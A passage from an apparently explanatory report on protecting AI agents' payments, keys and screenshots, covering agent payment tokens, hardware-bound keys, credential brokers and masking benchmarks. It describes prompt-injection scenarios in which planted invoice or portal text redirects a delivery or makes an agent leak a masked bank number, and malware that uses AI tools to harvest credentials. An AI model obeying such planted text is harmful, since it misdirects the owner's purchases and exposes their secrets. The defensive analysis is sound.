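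OpenAI launched the scheme in 2025 as Instant Checkout, which let US users buy from Etsy sellers within a chat (*Buy it in ChatGPT*). By March 2026, OpenAI was moving Instant Checkout into the apps that run inside ChatGPT, and Shopify's merchants were to complete most sales on their own websites, according to Digiday's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts*. The tokens have remained in use since then. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that the lenders Affirm and Klarna have adopted Stripe's tokens, and PayPal documents how sellers can accept OpenAI's delegated payments through its Braintree service. Stripe's documentation labels its own feature a private preview.

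**The card networks** issue tokens that look like card numbers, so they can work at shops that haven't adopted OpenAI's specification. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, a Stripe executive describes tokens from Visa and Mastercard that are "scoped to the customer's intent" and work wherever those cards do. This scope is looser than a limit to one seller. A network normally receives the seller's identity and the amount of a purchase but not a list of the goods, so it could enforce "under $100" more easily than "only printer paper".

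The clearest example in use is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items, total and card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the rollout begins with ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US, through its personal agents, called dots. OpenAI plans to add spending rules later that would let an agent buy without asking each time, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

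Neither The Paypers nor the Hindustan Times reports whether the network would refuse a Wallet token at a different shop or for a larger amount. This matters if the agent types the token into a checkout page, because the number and code could then appear in a screenshot. That exposure is harmless if the token works for only one purchase, but if it works anywhere until it expires, someone who sees the screenshot could use it as a temporary card number.

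Stripe offers developers a similar choice. *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how a user gives an agent access to their Link wallet, and the agent then requests either a shared payment token or a one-time card for each purchase. The one-time card should suit a shop whose checkout accepts only card numbers.

**Google's scheme**, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), is mainly about accountability. It relies on signed records of what the buyer authorised, so the bank and the seller have evidence if the buyer later disputes a purchase. McConnon reports in *AI shops, so you don't drop* that over 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, backed AP2 at its launch in 2025. Their backing shows interest in a standard, but not that shops are taking payments with it.

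| Scheme | Limits on the token | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's specification, with Stripe | Seller, amount and time; one use | Launched in 2025, later moved into apps |
| ChatGPT Wallet | User approves each purchase; token expires | Some US subscribers since November 2026 |
| AP2 | Depends on what the buyer signs | Backed by over 60 companies; no evidence here of purchases |

A valid token doesn't guarantee that the order is correct. If planted text has changed the delivery address, the token will still pay the right shop the right $84, but the paper will go to a stranger. The owner should check the address as well as the total before approving. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) notes that the tokens work with existing checkouts but that fraud filters may still decline them. The shop may therefore not accept the order even after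 a token has been issued.

### Keys that can't be copied

Payment tokens limit the damage a copied credential can do, but the supplier's access key in the broker is an ordinary bearer token without that protection. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes replacing such tokens with private keys that never leave a computer's security chip. It cites a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI tools on those machines to search for them.

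The proposal adapts passkeys, which normally need a person to approve each use, to programs that run unattended. If the supplier supported it, the invoice task would work like this:

1. During setup, the security chip in the shop's PC creates a pair of keys for this supplier alone. The supplier gets the public key, and the private key stays in the chip.
2. The owner uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which states what the agent may do there, until when, and which actions need fresh approval.
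3. When the agent wants to download an invoice, the supplier's server sends a one-time challenge.
4. The runtime, the program that launches the agent and controls its network connections, supplies the server's address from the live connection. The model has no say in it.
5. The authenticator, a separate program that has access to the chip, checks the mandate and signs the request.
6. The supplier verifies the signature and issues a short-lived access token that works only together with the same private key.

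The signature covers several things at once:

*signature* = Sign(*k*, *address*, *challenge*, *counter*, *action*, *mandate*)

Here *k* is the private key for this supplier, *counter* goes up with every request, and *mandate* is a short code calculated from the text the owner signed. As with an ordinary passkey, a phishing site can't use the signature and nobody can reuse a recorded one. For an action that needs fresh approval, such as changing bank details, the authenticator first sends a summary to the owner's phone, and the approval covers only that action.

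Ganesan hasn't yet built a full version of his design and reports no measurements of its speed, usability or security. He predicts that it would have blocked three of the five real incidents he considers and contained the other two.

A hijacked agent can still misuse anything the mandate allows. Hardware also protects the key better against copying than against unauthorised use, because most desktop operating systems can't prove to the chip which program is asking for a signature. The authenticator has to check that itself, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check. The attacker could then use the key while in control of the PC but couldn't copy it, which is still better than having an access key stolen.

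Adoption is the bigger obstacle for the shop owner, because the supplier would have to accept these signatures. For services that don't accept them, Ganesan falls back on a broker with ordinary tokens, which brings back the risk of theft.

### If someone breaks into the broker

Keeping keys in one place makes that place worth attacking. Jin and colleagues call the broker "a high-value target" and say that CapSeal does not protect against attackers with full control of the machine. Kenney and colleagues give an example from 2024, when the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored and advised them to replace their keys. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret.

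Suppose a company has *n* agents with one key each. If an attacker has a chance *q* of stealing any given agent's key in a year, the company can expect to lose *nq* keys a year. If it moves all the keys to a broker, and an attacker has a chance *b* of emptying the broker in a year, the expected loss is *nb*. With 20 agents, *q* at 5% and *b* at 1%, the broker reduces the expected loss from one key a year to 0.2, but it adds a 1% chance each year of losing all 20 at once. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find, but they illustrate how a broker can be the safer choice on average and still need more protection than any single agent.

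Scattered keys are often a bigger problem than in this example, because one machine may hold several. The audit reported in *Caging the Agents* found credentials in start-up scripts, project folders and configuration files that every account on the machine could read.

The most useful precaution is to give the broker keys with fewer permissions. If the supplier can issue a key that only reads invoices, someone who steals it from the broker can't place orders, just as a limited role restricts an agent that signs in. The company can also keep payment credentials and invoice keys in separate brokers, so that one break-in doesn't expose both. The broker should also run on a separate machine from the agents, or at least under a separate account.

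Some brokers can move their most sensitive work into a protected area of the processor that even the operating system can't normally read. Jin and colleagues propose this for CapSeal but did not include it in the prototype they tested. This protection makes keys harder to steal, but an attacker who controls the broker's policy could still instruct the protected code to use them.

After a break-in, the company needs to know what the broker did. CapSeal and Ganesan's design both link each log entry to the one before it. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry and *H* is a function that condenses data into a short code, the log stores

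*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Changing an old entry changes every code after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so Ganesan's design regularly sends the latest code to an outside service that the attacker can't alter. The chain protects the record up to the break-in, but a compromised broker can still add false entries afterwards.

For one shop with one supplier, a dedicated broker is probably not worth the trouble. The small read-only download program suggested earlier does the same job and is easier to maintain. A company with dozens of agents and keys has a better reason to run a broker, and the staff to maintain it.

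### When there is only a graphical interface

Many suppliers have no API, so agents have to sign in to their websites. 1Password helps these agents fill in the sign-in form, and it has separate tools that let sandboxed coding agents work with placeholders for secrets.

The service can still carry out the whole operation if it has its own browser. An ordinary script signs in to the portal, opens the invoice list, finds number 1042, downloads the file and signs out. The agent never has the password or the session, so text planted in the invoice can't make the agent change the delivery address at the portal. The script needs the same separation from the agent as any other broker, and it should use the limited portal account in case someone breaks into the script.

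However, scripts can break when the supplier moves a button, adds a CAPTCHA or asks the customer to accept new terms, and a person then has to fix them. A computer-use agent copes better with such changes, so a developer might put one inside the service to operate the browser. That second agent would have the signed-in session and would read the portal's pages, including any text an attacker had planted there. It would need all the same restrictions as the first agent, though it could do without access to the shop's accounts and email.

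It also helps to divide the task. A script can download the invoice, which requires the portal session but almost no judgment. The agent can then read the invoice and enter it in the accounts, which takes more judgment but doesn't require access to the portal. The script will sometimes fail, perhaps a few times a year. When it does, it should stop and notify the owner rather than hand its signed-in browser to the agent.

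## Masking screenshots and transcripts before the model sees them

An agent that enters invoices into accounting software has to read them, and an invoice may show details the agent doesn't need, such as the supplier's bank account number and a clerk's phone number. A credential broker doesn't hide these details, because they aren't sign-in credentials. It also can't hide a customer's message that pops up over the accounting program, or a new access key that a settings page displays before any vault has stored it.

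Masking hides or replaces such items before the model receives them. The masking software has to run on the owner's PC or on a server the owner trusts. If it used a cloud model to identify what to hide, the raw screenshot would leave the shop before it was masked.

### From the real screen to the masked one

Suppose invoice 1042 is open on a screen 2,560 pixels wide and 1,440 high. Masking could work like this:

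1. The software captures the screen and keeps the image on the PC.
2. It finds the text with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text. A second detector finds buttons, icons and pictures. Each item gets a rectangle.
3. It classifies the items. Digits after "IBAN" are a bank account number, and an amount after "Total due" is the total.
4. It compares the items with the task. To enter the invoice, the agent needs the supplier, number, date, tax and total.
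5. It covers or replaces the other private items, and does the same in any page text or accessibility data that goes to the model.
6. It sends the masked image, reduced to 1,280 by 720 pixels.
7. The model asks for a click at (512, 371). The software doubles both numbers and clicks at (1024, 742) on the real screen.

| On the page | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Supplier, invoice number and date | The original |
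| Tax and total | The original |
| Supplier's bank account number | "[ACCOUNT_1]" |
| Clerk's name and phone number | "[PERSON_1]" and "[PHONE_1]" |
| Customer's message in the corner | A black box |
| Menus and buttons | The original |

Hiding the account number prevents the agent from noticing when it differs from the one on last month's invoice, and a changed number is a common sign of payment fraud. The masking software could compare the two numbers and add "same as on file" to the label if they match.

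The agent may also need to use a value that is hidden from it. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier phone system that replaces names, phone numbers and addresses with labels and translates the agent's actions back through a local proxy. *PrivacyGuard* (2026) also proposes references to personal data that can be resolved locally. Such software needs the same destination check as a password broker. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text in the invoice to make the agent type "[ACCOUNT_1]" into a public comment, and the software would fill in the real number.

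### Black boxes, blurring, labels and substitutes

*GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of hiding private items, using 241 recorded agent tasks with 4,080 screenshots from emulated Android phones and Linux PCs. People had marked the private regions, so the comparison didn't depend on how well software could find them.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B tried to recover private items from the public half of the masked screenshots. In another, seven models planned their next steps from masked screenshots. GPT-5 compared each plan with the same model's plan for the original screenshot and scored the match from 0 (unrelated plans) to 4 (same action and intent).

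| Mask | Private items not recovered | Average planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 93.4–98.1% | 1.97 |
| Mosaic (coarse pixelation) | 94.0–98.5% | 2.06 |
| Random blocks over part of the region | 87.1–88.2% | 2.11 |
| Realistic substitute | 81.2–87.4% | 1.79 |

A solid black box leaves no pixels to read. The items the models recovered from those screenshots were outside the boxes, mainly because the annotators overlooked them. The mosaic did equally well here, but neither model was built to reverse pixelation. If a bank account number is in a known font, software can pixelate possible digits and compare them with the image, so a black box is safer.

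To make the realistic substitutes, the researchers had a small language model replace the text with other text of the same type and length. The software skipped regions without readable text, which may explain part of the extra leakage. The scoring method may also explain part of the low planning score, since a plan to open a message from a substituted name looks different from one that uses the real name, even if both lead to the same click.

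Replacing sensitive values with substitutes is risky in bookkeeping. If the masking software mistook an invoice total for a reference number and replaced it with a similar figure, the agent would enter a false amount without any sign of a problem. If the software covered the total with a black box instead, the agent would have no number to enter.

Typed labels such as "[ACCOUNT_1]" avoid this mistake. They reveal the type of each hidden item, but this also helps the model understand the form, and a repeated label shows that two hidden values are the same. On the invoice page, labels are suitable for the bank details, and anything unrelated to the task can be blacked out.

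### Finding what to hide

In practice, nobody marks the private regions by hand. Eight models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to find them in the GUIGuard-Bench screenshots. The averages were:

| | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a screenshot contained private content | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Private items found | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Items found with risk, category and need for the task all correct | 8.8% | 0.6% |

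The researchers blame the weaker PC results on dense desktop screens with more text and overlapping private items. This is a problem for agents on office PCs, though the 13.5% figure probably understates how much a mask would hide. An item counted as found only if the model's rectangle closely matched the annotator's, so a box that covered an account number and half the page would have counted as a miss. The private items also included trivial ones, such as the current time. Newer models may do better than these, which date from late 2025, but a small shop can't run a model of this size on its own PC.

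A small detector trained for one kind of page may be more practical. In *WebPII*, Zhao (2026) trained one on 44,865 synthetic images of shopping sites. It scored 0.753 on a standard detection measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.357 for a method based on extracting text. The measure combines missed items with false alarms, so this score doesn't mean the detector finds 75% of account numbers. It took 20 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

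### Deciding what the task needs

Masking software has to find an account number and then decide whether to hide it. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision on 832 screens rebuilt as web pages with invented data. The screens covered three fictional users, in healthcare, online sales and office work. For each screen, the software had to show everything, mask something or ask the user.

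"Mask" was the right answer for 438 of the screens, so a program that always answered "mask" would have scored 52.6%. Searching for familiar patterns, such as phone numbers, scored 55.7%. A local vision-language model scored 53.3% without stored privacy rules and 71.7% when it could look up rules for the user and task. With the rules, it still failed to mask 19.6% of the screens that needed masking, and it asked the user in only 37.7% of the cases where it should have.

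A cloud model with full context but no rules scored 16.6%, mostly because it asked about almost everything, and it had received every raw screenshot. These results support keeping local rules, such as "show invoice totals but never bank details", although rules written for three invented users may not suit a real shop. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether an agent could finish its task afterwards.

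CAPED, which is designed for phones, was tested with a working agent. A local language model first turns the user's request into a short list of what the agent may need, such as a named person in a particular app. CAPED then sets a default for each screen:

- In settings and similar screens, it shows everything.
- In photo galleries, maps, files and financial screens, it shows text and hides pictures.
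- In messages, contacts and health screens, it hides both.

CAPED then reveals the items that match the task and replaces names and similar details with labels in any text it shows. If the agent tries to click a masked region, CAPED can ask the user to reveal it for that action. The test runs rarely used this feature, and a program approved the requests automatically, so the runs don't show how real users would respond.

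Shen and colleagues planted private facts in apps and ran 28 tasks under each form of protection. A model, GPT-5.4, then judged which facts it could infer from the screenshots sent during a task. For each completed task, the researchers calculated

*leakage* = Σ *w*ᵢλᵢ ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ

The sums cover the planted facts that the task didn't require. λᵢ is 1 if the judge could infer fact *i* and 0 if not, and the weight *w*ᵢ runs from 1 for a minor fact to 3 for health, financial or legal information.

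| Protection | Tasks completed | Average leakage in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 28 | 0.766 |
| Text replacement only | 24 of 28 | 0.752 |
| CAPED without the list of task needs | 9 of 28 | 0.028 |
| Full CAPED | 25 of 28 | 0.268 |

Text replacement achieved little because much of the information was in pictures and layout. Without the list of needs, CAPED hid so much that the agent usually failed. The full version looks like a good compromise mostly because of its advantage in imitation apps and simple local ones. In nine tasks with Gmail, Drive and Photos, leakage fell only from 0.433 to 0.347.

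CAPED would also need changes before it could protect the shop's invoices. It treats unfamiliar apps as public, so an accounting program it didn't recognise would get the weakest protection. On a recognised financial screen, it would leave text visible and hide the bank account number only if its label step detected it.

### Working from a masked screen

Masking makes an agent less capable even when it hides the right things. In the GUIGuard-Bench planning test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, averaging 2.98 on Android and 2.64 on PC, both below the 3 that the researchers consider acceptable. Three small models built to operate interfaces averaged between 0.55 and 1.78 overall. The models only planned from recorded screenshots, so their mistakes couldn't accumulate as they would in a real task.

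Masking also made clicking less accurate. Three general-purpose models had to locate a described button or link in Android screenshots, and black boxes over the private regions reduced their accuracy from about 97% to between 71% and 78%. The researchers suggest having the cloud model plan from the masked image and a local model find the click position on the real screen. In the invoice example, the cloud model would ask to click "Save" instead of giving coordinates.

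In CAPED's broader test, an agent running the small model GUI-Owl-7B completed 77 of 116 ordinary Android tasks without protection and 64 with it. The extra failures more often occurred because the altered screenshots led the agent to take a different path or use up its allotted steps, and rarely because a mask covered a button it needed. CAPED also added about 2.3 seconds to each step on the researchers' equipment.

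The shop owner may accept fewer completed tasks if the failures are visible. A misplaced click in the accounting program is more serious, so someone should still check the agent's draft before approving it.

### Replacing secrets in text

Agents that use a command line or page text send the model a growing transcript of what they have read. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) is software that rewrites this transcript before it leaves the computer. For example, a command that lists running programs may print an access key. SlotGuard replaces the key with a made-up one in the same format and stores the pair locally. If the model later uses the made-up key in a command, SlotGuard swaps in the real one just before the command runs, without sending it to the model provider.

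SlotGuard also replaces private parts of file paths but keeps useful clues, such as the ".pdf" ending. It tracks secrets that appear inside longer strings or in pieces. Simpler versions without this tracking leaked 23.5% of the planted credentials, while the full version leaked none of the 852.

Task success on 200 test tasks depended heavily on the type of replacement:

| Protection | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
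|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| SlotGuard | 98.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% | 89.5% |
| Typed labels | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% | 38.5% |
| Generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Generic redaction removed the structure that the models needed to write valid commands. SlotGuard's replacements kept it, so the models' success rates were near normal. However, the transcripts were synthetic, and Xia and Park say that SlotGuard isn't guaranteed to detect every sensitive value. Even if the 852 credentials had been a random sample, zero leaks would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate was below about 0.35%.

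These results don't show how SlotGuard would perform on screenshots, because it receives exact characters. Screenshot software must first recognise the characters in an image, and one misread digit can prevent a match. SlotGuard also can't hide faces or photographs. Realistic substitutes did worst in the GUIGuard-Bench planning test, so the best replacement for text may not be the best for images.

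### When the detector misses one secret in a hundred

If misses are independent, a detector that catches 99% of secrets has about a 39% chance of missing at least one over 50 exposures (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The risk accumulates with each exposure, as it does with repeated phishing attempts.

Misses are probably not independent. If the same account number appears 50 times on identical pages, a detector that always treats the same image the same way will either catch it every time or miss it every time. Suppose 200 shops each display one secret 50 times, and the detector misses 1% of exposures on average. If misses were independent, about 79 shops would leak their secret at least once. If each shop's pages were identical, about 2 shops would, but each would leak it all 50 times. The expected total is 100 missed exposures either way.

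Most real use probably falls between these extremes. For example, scrolling may cut off the word "IBAN" on one visit but not on the next. A redesign of the portal could also raise the 1% miss rate on every page at once. An attacker could lay out a page so that the detector misses something, and an average measured on ordinary pages is a poor guide to that risk.

If the detector misses a secret even once, the model's provider or the application may store the screenshot, and masking later ones doesn't remove that copy. Keeping secrets off the screen is a stronger guarantee than masking, at least against leaks through screenshots, because it doesn't depend on a detector. A broker should therefore hold the portal password, and the owner should open pages that display new access keys only when the agent can't see the screen. The broker's pause during sign-in serves the same purpose for a few seconds.

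Masking software can also hide everything except what it recognises as necessary, which makes its mistakes safer. If it fails to recognise an invoice's total, the agent can't finish, but the bank details usually stay hidden. For invoices in a familiar layout, a local script could instead send the model only the supplier, invoice number, date, tax and total as text.

### Windows that screenshots leave out

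Operating systems can keep whole windows out of screenshots, which doesn't depend on a detector finding each secret. This is useful for password managers, banking programs and private messages. On Windows, a program can mark its own window so that captures show a black area or omit the window. Android has a similar setting, which banking apps often use. macOS has one too, but some newer capture methods may ignore it.

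However, the setting is too coarse for the invoice page. The total and the bank details are in the same browser window, so excluding the window hides both. The owner also usually can't apply the setting to someone else's program, because a program has to apply it to itself. If the accounting program did apply it, an agent that relies on screenshots couldn't use the program.

Leaving a window out of the screenshot altogether can cause misplaced clicks. The screenshot shows whatever is behind the window, but the window is still on the real screen, so an agent that tries to click a button it sees in the screenshot may click the hidden window instead. Blacking out the window at least shows the agent that something is in the way. Neither method necessarily hides the window's text from accessibility tools or stops the agent from pasting something copied from it.

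The agent's application can instead capture only the window the task needs, so messages in other windows stay out of the image without masking. Before it clicks, the application must add the window's position to the model's coordinates and check that nothing has covered the window. Running the agent in its own session, as described earlier, is a simpler way to keep the owner's windows out of its screenshots. The masking software then has to deal only with the invoice itself.
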